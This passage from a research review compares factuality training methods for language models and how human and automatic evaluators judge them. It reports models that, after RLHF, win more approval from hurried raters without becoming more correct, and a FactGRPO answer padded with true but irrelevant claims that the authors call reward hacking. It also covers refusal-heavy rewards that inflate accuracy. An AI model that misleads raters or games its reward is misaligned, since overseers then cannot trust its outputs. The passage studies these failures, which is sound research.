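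A second reason is that the trained models answer questions they should decline. Gemma classified 85.4% of the base models' refusals as being on questions that the passages didn't answer. The ASC models attempted most of these questions, and won only 32.3% of the 181 comparisons in which the base model rightly refused. They won 51.5% of the comparisons in which both models answered.

Two graduate-level annotators also compared answers without knowing which method had produced them. Across 75 pairs, they preferred ASC's answer in 22 and the base model's in 12, and rated 41 as ties. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Against GRPO with a KL penalty, ASC won 28 pairs and lost 14, which is stronger evidence of a difference.

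### What people found on ELI5

The annotators also checked single sentences by Llama-3.1-8B on ELI5, a set of questions from people who want a simple explanation. They found that 33.2% of the base model's self-written sentences were unsupported, compared with 24.8% after training with ASC. These rates can be compared with the automatic evaluators' results, but the annotators read one randomly chosen sentence from each model for each of 250 questions, while the evaluators scored every self-written sentence for 1,000 questions.

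| Who or what judged | Before, % unsupported | After, % unsupported | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 33.2 | 24.8 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 27.9 | 17.4 | 10.5 |
| MiniCheck-Flan-T5 | 30.9 | 19.2 | 11.7 |
| AlignScore | 23.4 | 15.2 | 8.2 |

The drop in the annotators' ratings is 80% as large as the drop in Gemma's scores in points. In relative terms, the rate fell by 25% in the annotators' ratings and by 38% in Gemma's scores. Gemma's scores may overstate the gain, but the data can't establish this. Pham and colleagues report a p-value of 0.01 for the annotators' result, which implies a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 points, and all three automatic figures lie within that margin of the annotators' figure. The sampling could also produce a difference, because taking one sentence per answer weights short and long answers equally, whereas scoring every sentence gives long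 answers more weight.

The human check therefore confirms that the model's own sentences became more reliable, probably by at least 2 points. Gemma also seems no less accurate on the trained models' text than on the base models'. On a separate set of sentences, its judgments matched the annotators' for 90.8% of those from ASC and 85.5% of those from the base models.

All of these results come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the annotators checked sentences from only one training run. Pham and colleagues repeated ASC only on the two Qwen models and trained each baseline once. Chance affects the results. On ExpertQA, three ASC runs of Qwen3.5-4B had error rates of 6.5%, 7.9% and 8.6%, compared with 8.7% for the base model. They also tried only one strength for each penalty. They argue that no other KL setting would remove the shortcuts, but they did not test any others.

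The copy test only matches strings of words, so a model could avoid it by changing one word in every five. The ASC models did not learn to do this. They wrote fewer close paraphrases of the passages than their base models in 17 of the 20 combinations. A model trained for longer, or a larger one that paraphrases more easily, might still learn to do it.

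## Training on human ratings instead of a metric

Pham and colleagues had annotators check single sentences in one test and compare whole answers in another. Both tests rely on human judgement, but they measure different things. Papers that appeal to human judgement usually report one of three measures:

- *Claim-by-claim checking*: a rater compares each statement with evidence.
- *Truthfulness rating*: a rater reads the whole answer and says whether it is correct, with little or no time to look things up.
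- *Overall preference*: a rater scores an answer, or picks the better of two, by whatever standard she likes.

The weaknesses of the last two are easiest to see when developers train on them, because the model then learns whatever the raters reward.

### How much factual errors count in an overall score

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had Prolific workers judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, refusing a reasonable request or stating something false. Another group scored the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5.

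A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors much less. Training on such scores therefore rewards a model more for answering a question it would have refused than for correcting a false statement. But the estimate for factual errors is probably too low, because the workers agreed less about them than about any other kind of error, and noisy error marks shrink the estimated effect.

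The workers' general impression of a text also affected their factual judgements. When the researchers paired a text with the wrong prompt, workers marked more factual errors in it, although its statements were just as true.

### How confident wording hides errors

In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues added a hidden instruction to the prompt that changed the tone of the answer. They collected crowd ratings for 1,500 answers from five models, then checked 300 themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table shows the percentage of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

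| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 0.21 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 0.09 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 0.20 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 0.24 |

The error rate the crowd reported was 4.9 points lower for the assertive answers than for the cautious ones, while the rate the researchers reported was 12.1 points higher. A developer who relied on the crowd would have seen the assertive answers as an improvement. Complex language made little difference to how many errors the crowd missed.

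The researchers checked only about 60 answers per tone, so the rise in their own figure could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the gap between the two groups widens. It grows from 5.4 points for cautious answers to 22.3 for assertive ones, an increase more than twice its standard error. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased, and they could presumably recognise an assertive answer from its wording.

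The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for marking seven kinds of error in two answers, and median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on both answers. They also missed most contradictions of the prompt, where the evidence was already on the screen. They marked 2.6% of assertive answers as misrepresenting the prompt, while the researchers marked 19.3%.

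Suppose factuality training halves the share of answers with a factual error, from 20% to 10%, and also makes the model more cautious. At the ratios in the table, the crowd would report that this share rose from 4.2% to 5.7%.

Assertive answers also received higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), though this may be because better answers sound more assertive. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Command 52B. Cohere had fine-tuned Command 52B on preference scores without RLHF. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality, because the two models differ in many other ways.

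### Longer answers with more false claims

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how a preference reward affects factual accuracy in *FLAME*. They trained Llama-2 70B to imitate 3,200 human-written replies, then had the resulting model rate its own answers to other prompts and applied DPO to pairs of those answers. No people rated the answers, so the experiment tests a common substitute for human preference.

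With GPT-4 as the judge, the preference-trained model won 72.9% of comparisons against the model before DPO. The table shows the number of facts per answer, counted by FActScore, and the change in length.

| Benchmark | Correct facts | False facts | FActScore | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7 → 42.3 | +22% |
| Alpaca Fact | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6 → 41.6 | +64% |
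| FAVA | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4 → 52.9 | +69% |

Lin and colleagues argue that preference rewards favour long, detailed answers, and that the extra detail brings extra false claims. The number of false facts rose on all three benchmarks, which supports this explanation. Precision changed much less, and on Alpaca Fact it improved. The share of added facts that were false also varied widely. It was about 70% in biographies, compared with 13% on FAVA.

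Llama-2-Chat 70B, which Meta trained on human preferences, fits the same pattern. It beat Lin and colleagues' preference-trained model in 66.2% of comparisons, but its biographies contained an average of 43.6 false facts and 23.4 correct ones. Because Meta used its own private data, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the preferences.

Factuality can also improve while the win rate falls. When Lin and colleagues ran DPO on factuality pairs alone, false facts in biographies fell to 23.9, but the model won only 40.8% of comparisons with the preference-trained model. A falling win rate is therefore not evidence that a factuality gain isn't real.

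*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar trade-off after RLHF. The share of answers receiving the top satisfaction rating rose sharply to more than 80%, but unverified claims also became more common on both benchmarks tested.

### Higher approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's approval of answers with whether the answers were correct. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Readers without a time limit supplied the correct answers for the passages, and a full set of tests checked the programs.

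For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model using one of two reward models. The first was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the second on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

They then hired 35 people from Upwork, a freelancing site, for the reading task and 10 students for the programming task. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per answer, and the programmers had ten. In the table, approval is the percentage-point change in the share of answers that people judged correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

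| Task and reward | Approval | Judgements that were wrong, % | Wrong answers approved, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the raters ended up less accurate than chance, although they earned $3 for a right judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the case, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result.

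Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training set-up caused much of this. The reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they could not identify the right answer, and the model being trained received only the beginning of the passage. In about 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged the shortened passage insufficient to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its reward only by sounding right.

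Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version with general preferences. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage accounts for most of the improvement. They did not re-run the other two versions or repeat the human study.

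Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They say that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that withholding the passage from the reward model simulates people who have no time to read it.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads people by default. It weakens the human results much less, and those are the results that matter for judging factuality gains. The readers had the full passage and still approved more wrong answers after training, however unusual the training was. Hurried readers' approval can therefore rise by 6 to 14 points with almost no gain in correctness.

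### What each human measure can confirm

Claim-by-claim checking avoids most of these problems because the rater has to look for evidence for every statement, however confident it sounds. In the human study behind FActScore, one group of freelancers corrected the claims that a language model had extracted from each biography. Another group then labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported or irrelevant. When two people labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on which model had written the biographies.

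The "irrelevant" label makes this check stricter than the automatic version. Min and colleagues' percentages show that irrelevant claims count against an answer. For PerplexityAI, 64.9% of the labels were "supported", 11.1% "not supported" and 14.8% "irrelevant", and the rest were for prompts it declined. The score is

64.9 / (64.9 + 11.1 + 14.8) = 71.5%

An answer that gave Leon Wildes's profession and 30 true statements about immigration law would score about 3% under these rules, not 100%.

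Annotators still make errors when they check claims. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked unsupported and found that three were mislabelled, usually because the supporting sentence was on a different Wikipedia page. Like the automatic score, claim checking doesn't account for omissions or refusals.

Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography of 26 to 41 claims, or roughly 10 to 15 cents per claim. At their hourly rates of $15 to $25, $4 pays for about 10 to 16 minutes of work. The other costs in the table are based on Hosking and colleagues' pay rates and assume four raters per answer, as in their study.

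| Human measure | Cost per answer | What it can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim checking with evidence | About $4 | A gain in factual precision, and the absence of padding if raters mark irrelevant claims |
| Truthfulness rating of the whole answer | About £1.20 | A large gain, provided that the tone stays the same |
| Overall preference | About £0.60 | No factuality gain, but it can reveal that answers have become less useful |

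Crowd ratings of truthfulness can cost more than claim checking because they require more answers. Suppose again that training halves the share of answers with a factual error, from 20% to 10%, but this time the tone doesn't change. Raters who found every error would need about 200 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Hosking and colleagues' crowd reported errors at about a fifth of the true rate, so it would report a fall from 4.2% to 2.1% and would need about 1,100 answers from each model. Claim checking would then cost about $1,600 for the two models, and crowd ratings about £2,600.

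Although the raters were infertility specialists, their choice of the best response measures which treatment plans they liked, not which contained fewer false statements.

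## Five methods re-run on one benchmark

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers testing their own training methods. Amatya and colleagues instead re-ran five methods that other groups had published. They first rebuilt each method in its original setup, then applied all five to the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored the answers with the same metrics. In this common test, no method was substantially better than the untrained model. But most of the re-runs were shorter or less complete than the originals, which weakens the evidence against the methods.

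### What each method rewards

Lin and colleagues developed FLAME after finding that training on preference rewards adds false claims to answers. In their pilot study, Llama-2 7B wrote biographies with a FActScore of 55.4 when given retrieved passages, compared with 39.1 without them. But a model trained on the retrieval-based biographies scored only 35.7, less than the 37.9 of a model trained on biographies written without retrieval. DPO that preferred the retrieval-based biographies to the model's own lowered the score further, to 23.5, while DPO on the model's own biographies, ranked by FActScore, raised it to 41.6. Lin and colleagues infer that training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to invent things. FLAME therefore trains the model on its own answers to factual requests and on human answers to the rest. It then applies DPO to pairs of answers, some ranked by factual precision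 and others by how well they follow the instruction.

*FactAlign* uses Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains on individual texts labelled good or bad rather than on pairs. Training makes good texts more likely and bad ones less likely. An answer counts as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence counts as good only if the evidence supports every claim in it. The model writes new answers for labelling in each of three rounds, and the training set also includes general preference data. In the original experiments, Gemma-2B's F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5, mostly because its answers doubled in length, from 67 claims to 135. Precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%.

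FactGRPO is Amatya and colleagues' name for the method of Chen and colleagues, which rewards precision under VeriScore and a judge's preference.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trains reasoning models with GRPO on questions that have a known short answer. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. The model can earn further points for the right format and for the share of statements in its reasoning that a knowledge base supports. Leaving those further points aside, if the model is right with probability p, answering earns an average of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points, which is less than the 1 point for refusing whenever p is below 2/3.

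*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also trains on short questions. The model first answers each question six times. If at least one answer is correct, the model counts as having the knowledge, and if all six mean the same thing, it counts as honest. The prompt then describes this "knowledge state" in words. The reward is 1 for a correct answer plus a value between −2 and +2 for the state. As written, the state value depends only on the question, so it can't change which answer to a question scores highest. After training, a second model corrects the answers using passages from Wikipedia.

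### Results in the original setups

The table compares published results with re-run results. Only the changes are comparable across columns, because the re-runs used different checkers, judges or questions.

| Method and measure | Published | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, FActScore on biographies, standard training → FLAME | 42.3 → 47.9 | 51.6 → 54.2 |
| FLAME, win rate over standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
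| FactAlign, F1@100, released Llama-3-8B model | 80.0 → 87.3 | 41.5 → 44.1 |
| FactAlign, F1@100, retrained Gemma-2B | 61.7 → 86.5 | 42.8 → 40.1 |
| FactGRPO, precision on biographies | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| KnowRL, accuracy on answered questions, released model | 1.9 → 4.6 | 2.0 → 5.7 |
| FAITH, accuracy on known questions, gain from reinforcement learning | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Amatya and colleagues count FLAME's factuality gain as reproduced, but it was less than half the published size. The gain came mostly from a smaller drop in FActScore during DPO, from 54.6 to 54.2 with FLAME's version and from 53.9 to 51.6 with the standard one. FLAME finished only 0.3 points above ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which scored 53.9. The low win rate contradicts the claim that FLAME doesn't reduce helpfulness, though Amatya and colleagues had to replace the unreleased reward models and the retired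 judge, and either change could have contributed.

The released FactAlign model gives the best evidence of a real gain. It made about as many claims as its base model (45 compared with 46), but 19% fewer unsupported ones and 6% more supported ones. Precision rose from 67.5% to 73.0%, close to the published rise of 6.6 points. F1@100 rose by 2.7 points with web evidence (95% interval 1.3 to 4.2) and by 3.1 points with Wikipedia. But the test used the same kind of metric as the training, so it doesn't show that the gain carries over to a different metric.

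The failed FactAlign run is less informative because Amatya and colleagues trained it without the general preference data. The original FactAlign paper had reported that models trained without this data overfit and repeat themselves, with an F1@100 of 61.3, no better than before training.

For FAITH, even the published gain from reinforcement learning was small. Dong and colleagues report that, with Llama-3-8B, the full system's accuracy on known questions was 10.0 percentage points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over four datasets. Fine-tuning with the knowledge state in the prompt accounted for 8.2 of those points, reinforcement learning for 1.2 and the correction model for 0.6.

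### The common test

Amatya and colleagues had each model write about 490 biographies and answer about 250 factual requests from Alpaca-Fact. They scored these long answers with VeriScore, using K = 20 for biographies and K = 19 for Alpaca-Fact. They then repeated the scoring with a relevance filter, in which a language model labelled each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt and irrelevant claims earned no credit.

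| Model | Claims per biography | Precision, biographies | Filtered precision, biographies | Filtered F1@K, biographies | Precision, Alpaca-Fact | Filtered F1@K, Alpaca-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 | 0.618 | 0.500 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 | 0.621 | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 | 0.598 | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 | 0.582 | 0.500 |
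| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 | 0.624 | 0.489 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 | 0.101 | 0.012 |

The only significant gains were in FAITH's filtered precision, which rose because its answers were very short, and in FactGRPO's filtered F1@K on biographies, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342. The FactGRPO gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues set K to 23 instead of 20. The test detected KnowRL's 7-point loss of precision on biographies, so it would easily have detected a gain as large as the 21 points Chen and colleagues reported.

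On short questions, the models differed mainly in how often they declined to answer. The SimpleQA columns show the number of answers out of 1,000.

| Model | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, wrong | SimpleQA, declined | TruthfulQA, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34 | 154 | 812 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 32 | 155 | 813 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 32 | 146 | 822 | 40.3% |
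| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 17.0% |

FactGRPO gave 18 more correct answers on SimpleQA, but also 380 more wrong ones. Its reward did not cause this increase in wrong answers, because the model already declined only 416 questions after supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. FLAME gave 37 fewer wrong answers and only two fewer correct ones. Amatya and colleagues don't count this as a gain because accuracy over all questions didn't improve, but someone who prefers no answer to a false one might.

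### Higher scores without better answers

FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. They were this short because FAITH's supervised stage trains the model to imitate the short reference answers in question-answering datasets. On Alpaca-Fact, most of its answers contained no checkable claim, and Amatya and colleagues gave these a precision of zero. Excluding those answers would have raised FAITH's precision from 0.101 to 0.781.

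Dong and colleagues present FAITH as a method for factuality in general, but they define their task as giving short answers. The biography results therefore show that the method doesn't extend to long answers, not that it fails at its own task. The low score on TruthfulQA is harder to excuse.

KnowRL's accuracy rises because the metric counts only the questions a model attempts. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its base model attempted 449 and got 9 right, or 2.0%. The released KnowRL model attempted 35 and got 2 right, or 5.7%. Accuracy nearly tripled even though the number of correct answers fell by seven.

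Ren and colleagues report refusals openly. In one version of their paper, a 7-billion-parameter model refused 40.7% of 300 SimpleQA questions after training, up from 20.3%. Its accuracy on the rest rose from 2.09% to 2.81%, but it gave five correct answers both before and after. The main result they claim is a drop in wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% of all 300 questions. That drop is real, but it happened because the model refused more questions.

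For questions this hard, refusing is also the best strategy under their reward. In four of Amatya and colleagues' runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of training questions. These runs used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper, or skipped the initial supervised stage. In a run with the paper's settings and the supervised stage, refusals stayed at about 0.2% and the average reward was −0.64. Even a badly formatted refusal earns 0, so refusing would have scored higher, but the model did not learn to do so in 150 steps.

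Leon Wildes's biography illustrates the third way to raise a score. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. VeriScore counted nearly all of these claims as supported, and the factual part of the reward was 0.93. The relevance part was zero, but its maximum was only 0.1.

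Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. Their results show that the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer, but not that training made such claims more common. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained at least one, the low end of the range for the methods that wrote long answers (36% to 46%). On biographies, the relevance filter lowered FactGRPO's precision by 4.1 points, less than the 6.8 points for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, it lowered FactGRPO's precision slightly more than the untrained model's, by 15.3 points compared with 12.7.

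### Every reward applied to every model's answers

A model trained on a reward should at least score higher on that reward after training than before. To check this, Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with all five rewards. The table shows how much each average score differs from the untrained model's. It leaves out FAITH's answers, which were too short to compare.

| Answers by | FLAME reward | FactAlign reward | KnowRL reward | FactGRPO reward | FAITH reward |
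|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | −0.09 | −0.25 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +2.16 |
| FactAlign | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| KnowRL | −0.12 | +0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| FactGRPO | −0.40 | −2.24 | −0.35 | +1.03 | −3.97 |

Only FactAlign and FactGRPO scored significantly higher than the untrained model on their own rewards. FactGRPO's lead comes from formatting, because its reward gives −1 to any answer without a separate reasoning section, and no other model wrote one. KnowRL scored about the same as the untrained model on its own reward, and FLAME scored significantly lower on its own.

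FLAME's answers scored higher than the untrained model's on both the KnowRL and FAITH rewards, but did not improve significantly on any of the benchmarks. Amatya and colleagues conclude from such disagreements that the rewards favour length, format or brevity over factuality. The table only partly supports this, because they calculated the FLAME, FactAlign and FAITH rewards per thousand words, so those three columns partly measure length.

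The rewards recorded during training also hardly moved. FactGRPO's average was 0.704 over the first 80 steps and 0.718 over the last 80, and FAITH's rose from −0.37 to −0.34. In the equation ΔM = ΔQ + Δe, ΔM is the gain on the training metric, and it was close to zero for most of these models. With so little gain to carry over, the common test provides little evidence about whether gains on a training metric carry over to other metrics.

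### What the re-runs left out

Amatya and colleagues trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11% of the roughly 3,700 in the original. They also trained only adapters (small sets of added weights), whereas Chen and colleagues updated the whole model. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that their run shows the effect of a tenth of the original training budget and does not test the method itself.

But the short run can't explain everything. In Chen and colleagues' results, supervised fine-tuning alone raised precision by an average of 10.9 points. The re-run used the same 3,000 examples for this stage, but precision stayed at 0.353 on biographies and 0.616 on Alpaca-Fact. One possible reason is that the models in the common test received only the question. FactGRPO used its trained format, with reasoning before the reply, in 83% of biographies but only 60% of Alpaca-Fact answers and fewer than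 7% of answers to short questions.

The common test also departed from FLAME's central idea. For factual requests, the supervised stage reused Llama-2 70B's answers from the earlier re-run instead of using answers from the Llama-3.1 model being trained. Lin and colleagues' pilot study had found that training a model on another source's answers can make it less factual, even when those answers are better.

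KnowRL and FAITH were at a disadvantage too. KnowRL is designed for reasoning models that mark off their reasoning with tags, which Llama-3.1 never produced on open-ended prompts. In the original-setup re-run, FAITH's reinforcement learning used only 10,000 of the 93,904 training questions, and Amatya and colleagues left out the correction model because they didn't yet have its training data. They had contacted all five research teams, but only FAITH's had replied by the time of writing. That team supplied the data but had lost the settings for Llama-3.

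Each method ran only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. This also weakens the paper's conclusion that online and offline training perform alike. For every method with a separate supervised stage, the training after that stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and long-form scores by less than 3. One would expect changes this small if training stopped before either the online or the offline kind had much effect.

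### How much evaluation choices change the scores

The same answers can get very different scores depending on the evaluation method. If a change in method shifts all models' scores equally, it doesn't alter the gap between them, so the table also shows the gap between FactGRPO and the untrained model.

| Score | Evaluation choice | Untrained | FactGRPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, biographies | All claims | 0.351 | 0.342 | −0.009 |
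| Precision, biographies | Relevance filter | 0.283 | 0.301 | +0.018 |
| Precision, Alpaca-Fact | All claims | 0.618 | 0.624 | +0.006 |
| Precision, Alpaca-Fact | Relevance filter | 0.491 | 0.471 | −0.020 |
| F1@K, biographies | K = 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 | +0.022 |
| F1@K, biographies | K = 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 | +0.016 |
| Accuracy, TruthfulQA | GPT-4o as judge | 0.416 | 0.231 | −0.185 |
| Accuracy, TruthfulQA | gpt-oss-120b as judge | 0.466 | 0.294 | −0.172 |

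(The rows for K come from an earlier round of scoring and an earlier FactGRPO run, trained without the relevance term.)

The value of K and the choice of judge change the scores a lot but hardly affect the gap. Replacing GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as the judge changed up to a third of the verdicts on TruthfulQA, but FactGRPO and FAITH remained far behind. The relevance filter changes the gap by less than 3 points, but the differences are so small that this reverses which model looks better, in opposite directions on the two datasets.

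Changing the evidence had the largest effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140. FLAME and FactGRPO also moved from just below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was significant. This second small gain for FactGRPO, on evidence that its reward did not use, makes the method look slightly better than it does in the main comparison.

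Random variation also affects the scores. When VeriScore extracted claims from the same answers twice, the two lists were identical for fewer than half of the answers. In a similar test with SAFE, scoring one model twice on 64 prompts gave F1@100 values 1.5 points apart. Confirming a gain of one or two points on a small test set therefore requires a paired comparison, and preferably more than one round of scoring.

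### A human check of VeriScore

Two of the paper's authors labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing the automatic labels. They used up to ten search results per claim to judge whether it was supported, and counted it as unsupported if the results were inconclusive. They agreed on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore matched their verdict on 84% of those. The second figure is higher partly because it leaves out the claims on which they disagreed. Both also thought that 24 of the 300 items, such as bare song titles, were not claims at all.

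VeriScore's errors were very one-sided. Where the annotators agreed, 97% of the claims it had accepted were supported, but only 65% of those it had rejected were unsupported. The other 35% had support in the search results that the checker missed. If these rates apply to the untrained model's biographies, the share of claims with support would be

0.351 × 0.97 + 0.649 × 0.35 ≈ 0.57

instead of 0.35. VeriScore is therefore much better at confirming that a claim is supported than at finding errors. As a reward, it would often penalise a model for a claim that the search results support, so part of a gain could come from wording that is easier to match.

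The relevance filter showed the same weakness. Both annotators judged 99% of the claims it kept to be relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. The filter lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for the models that wrote long answers, and the true effect of irrelevant claims may be closer to half that. Using a filter this strict in a reward would also be risky, because training would discourage the relevant claims it removes as well as the padding.
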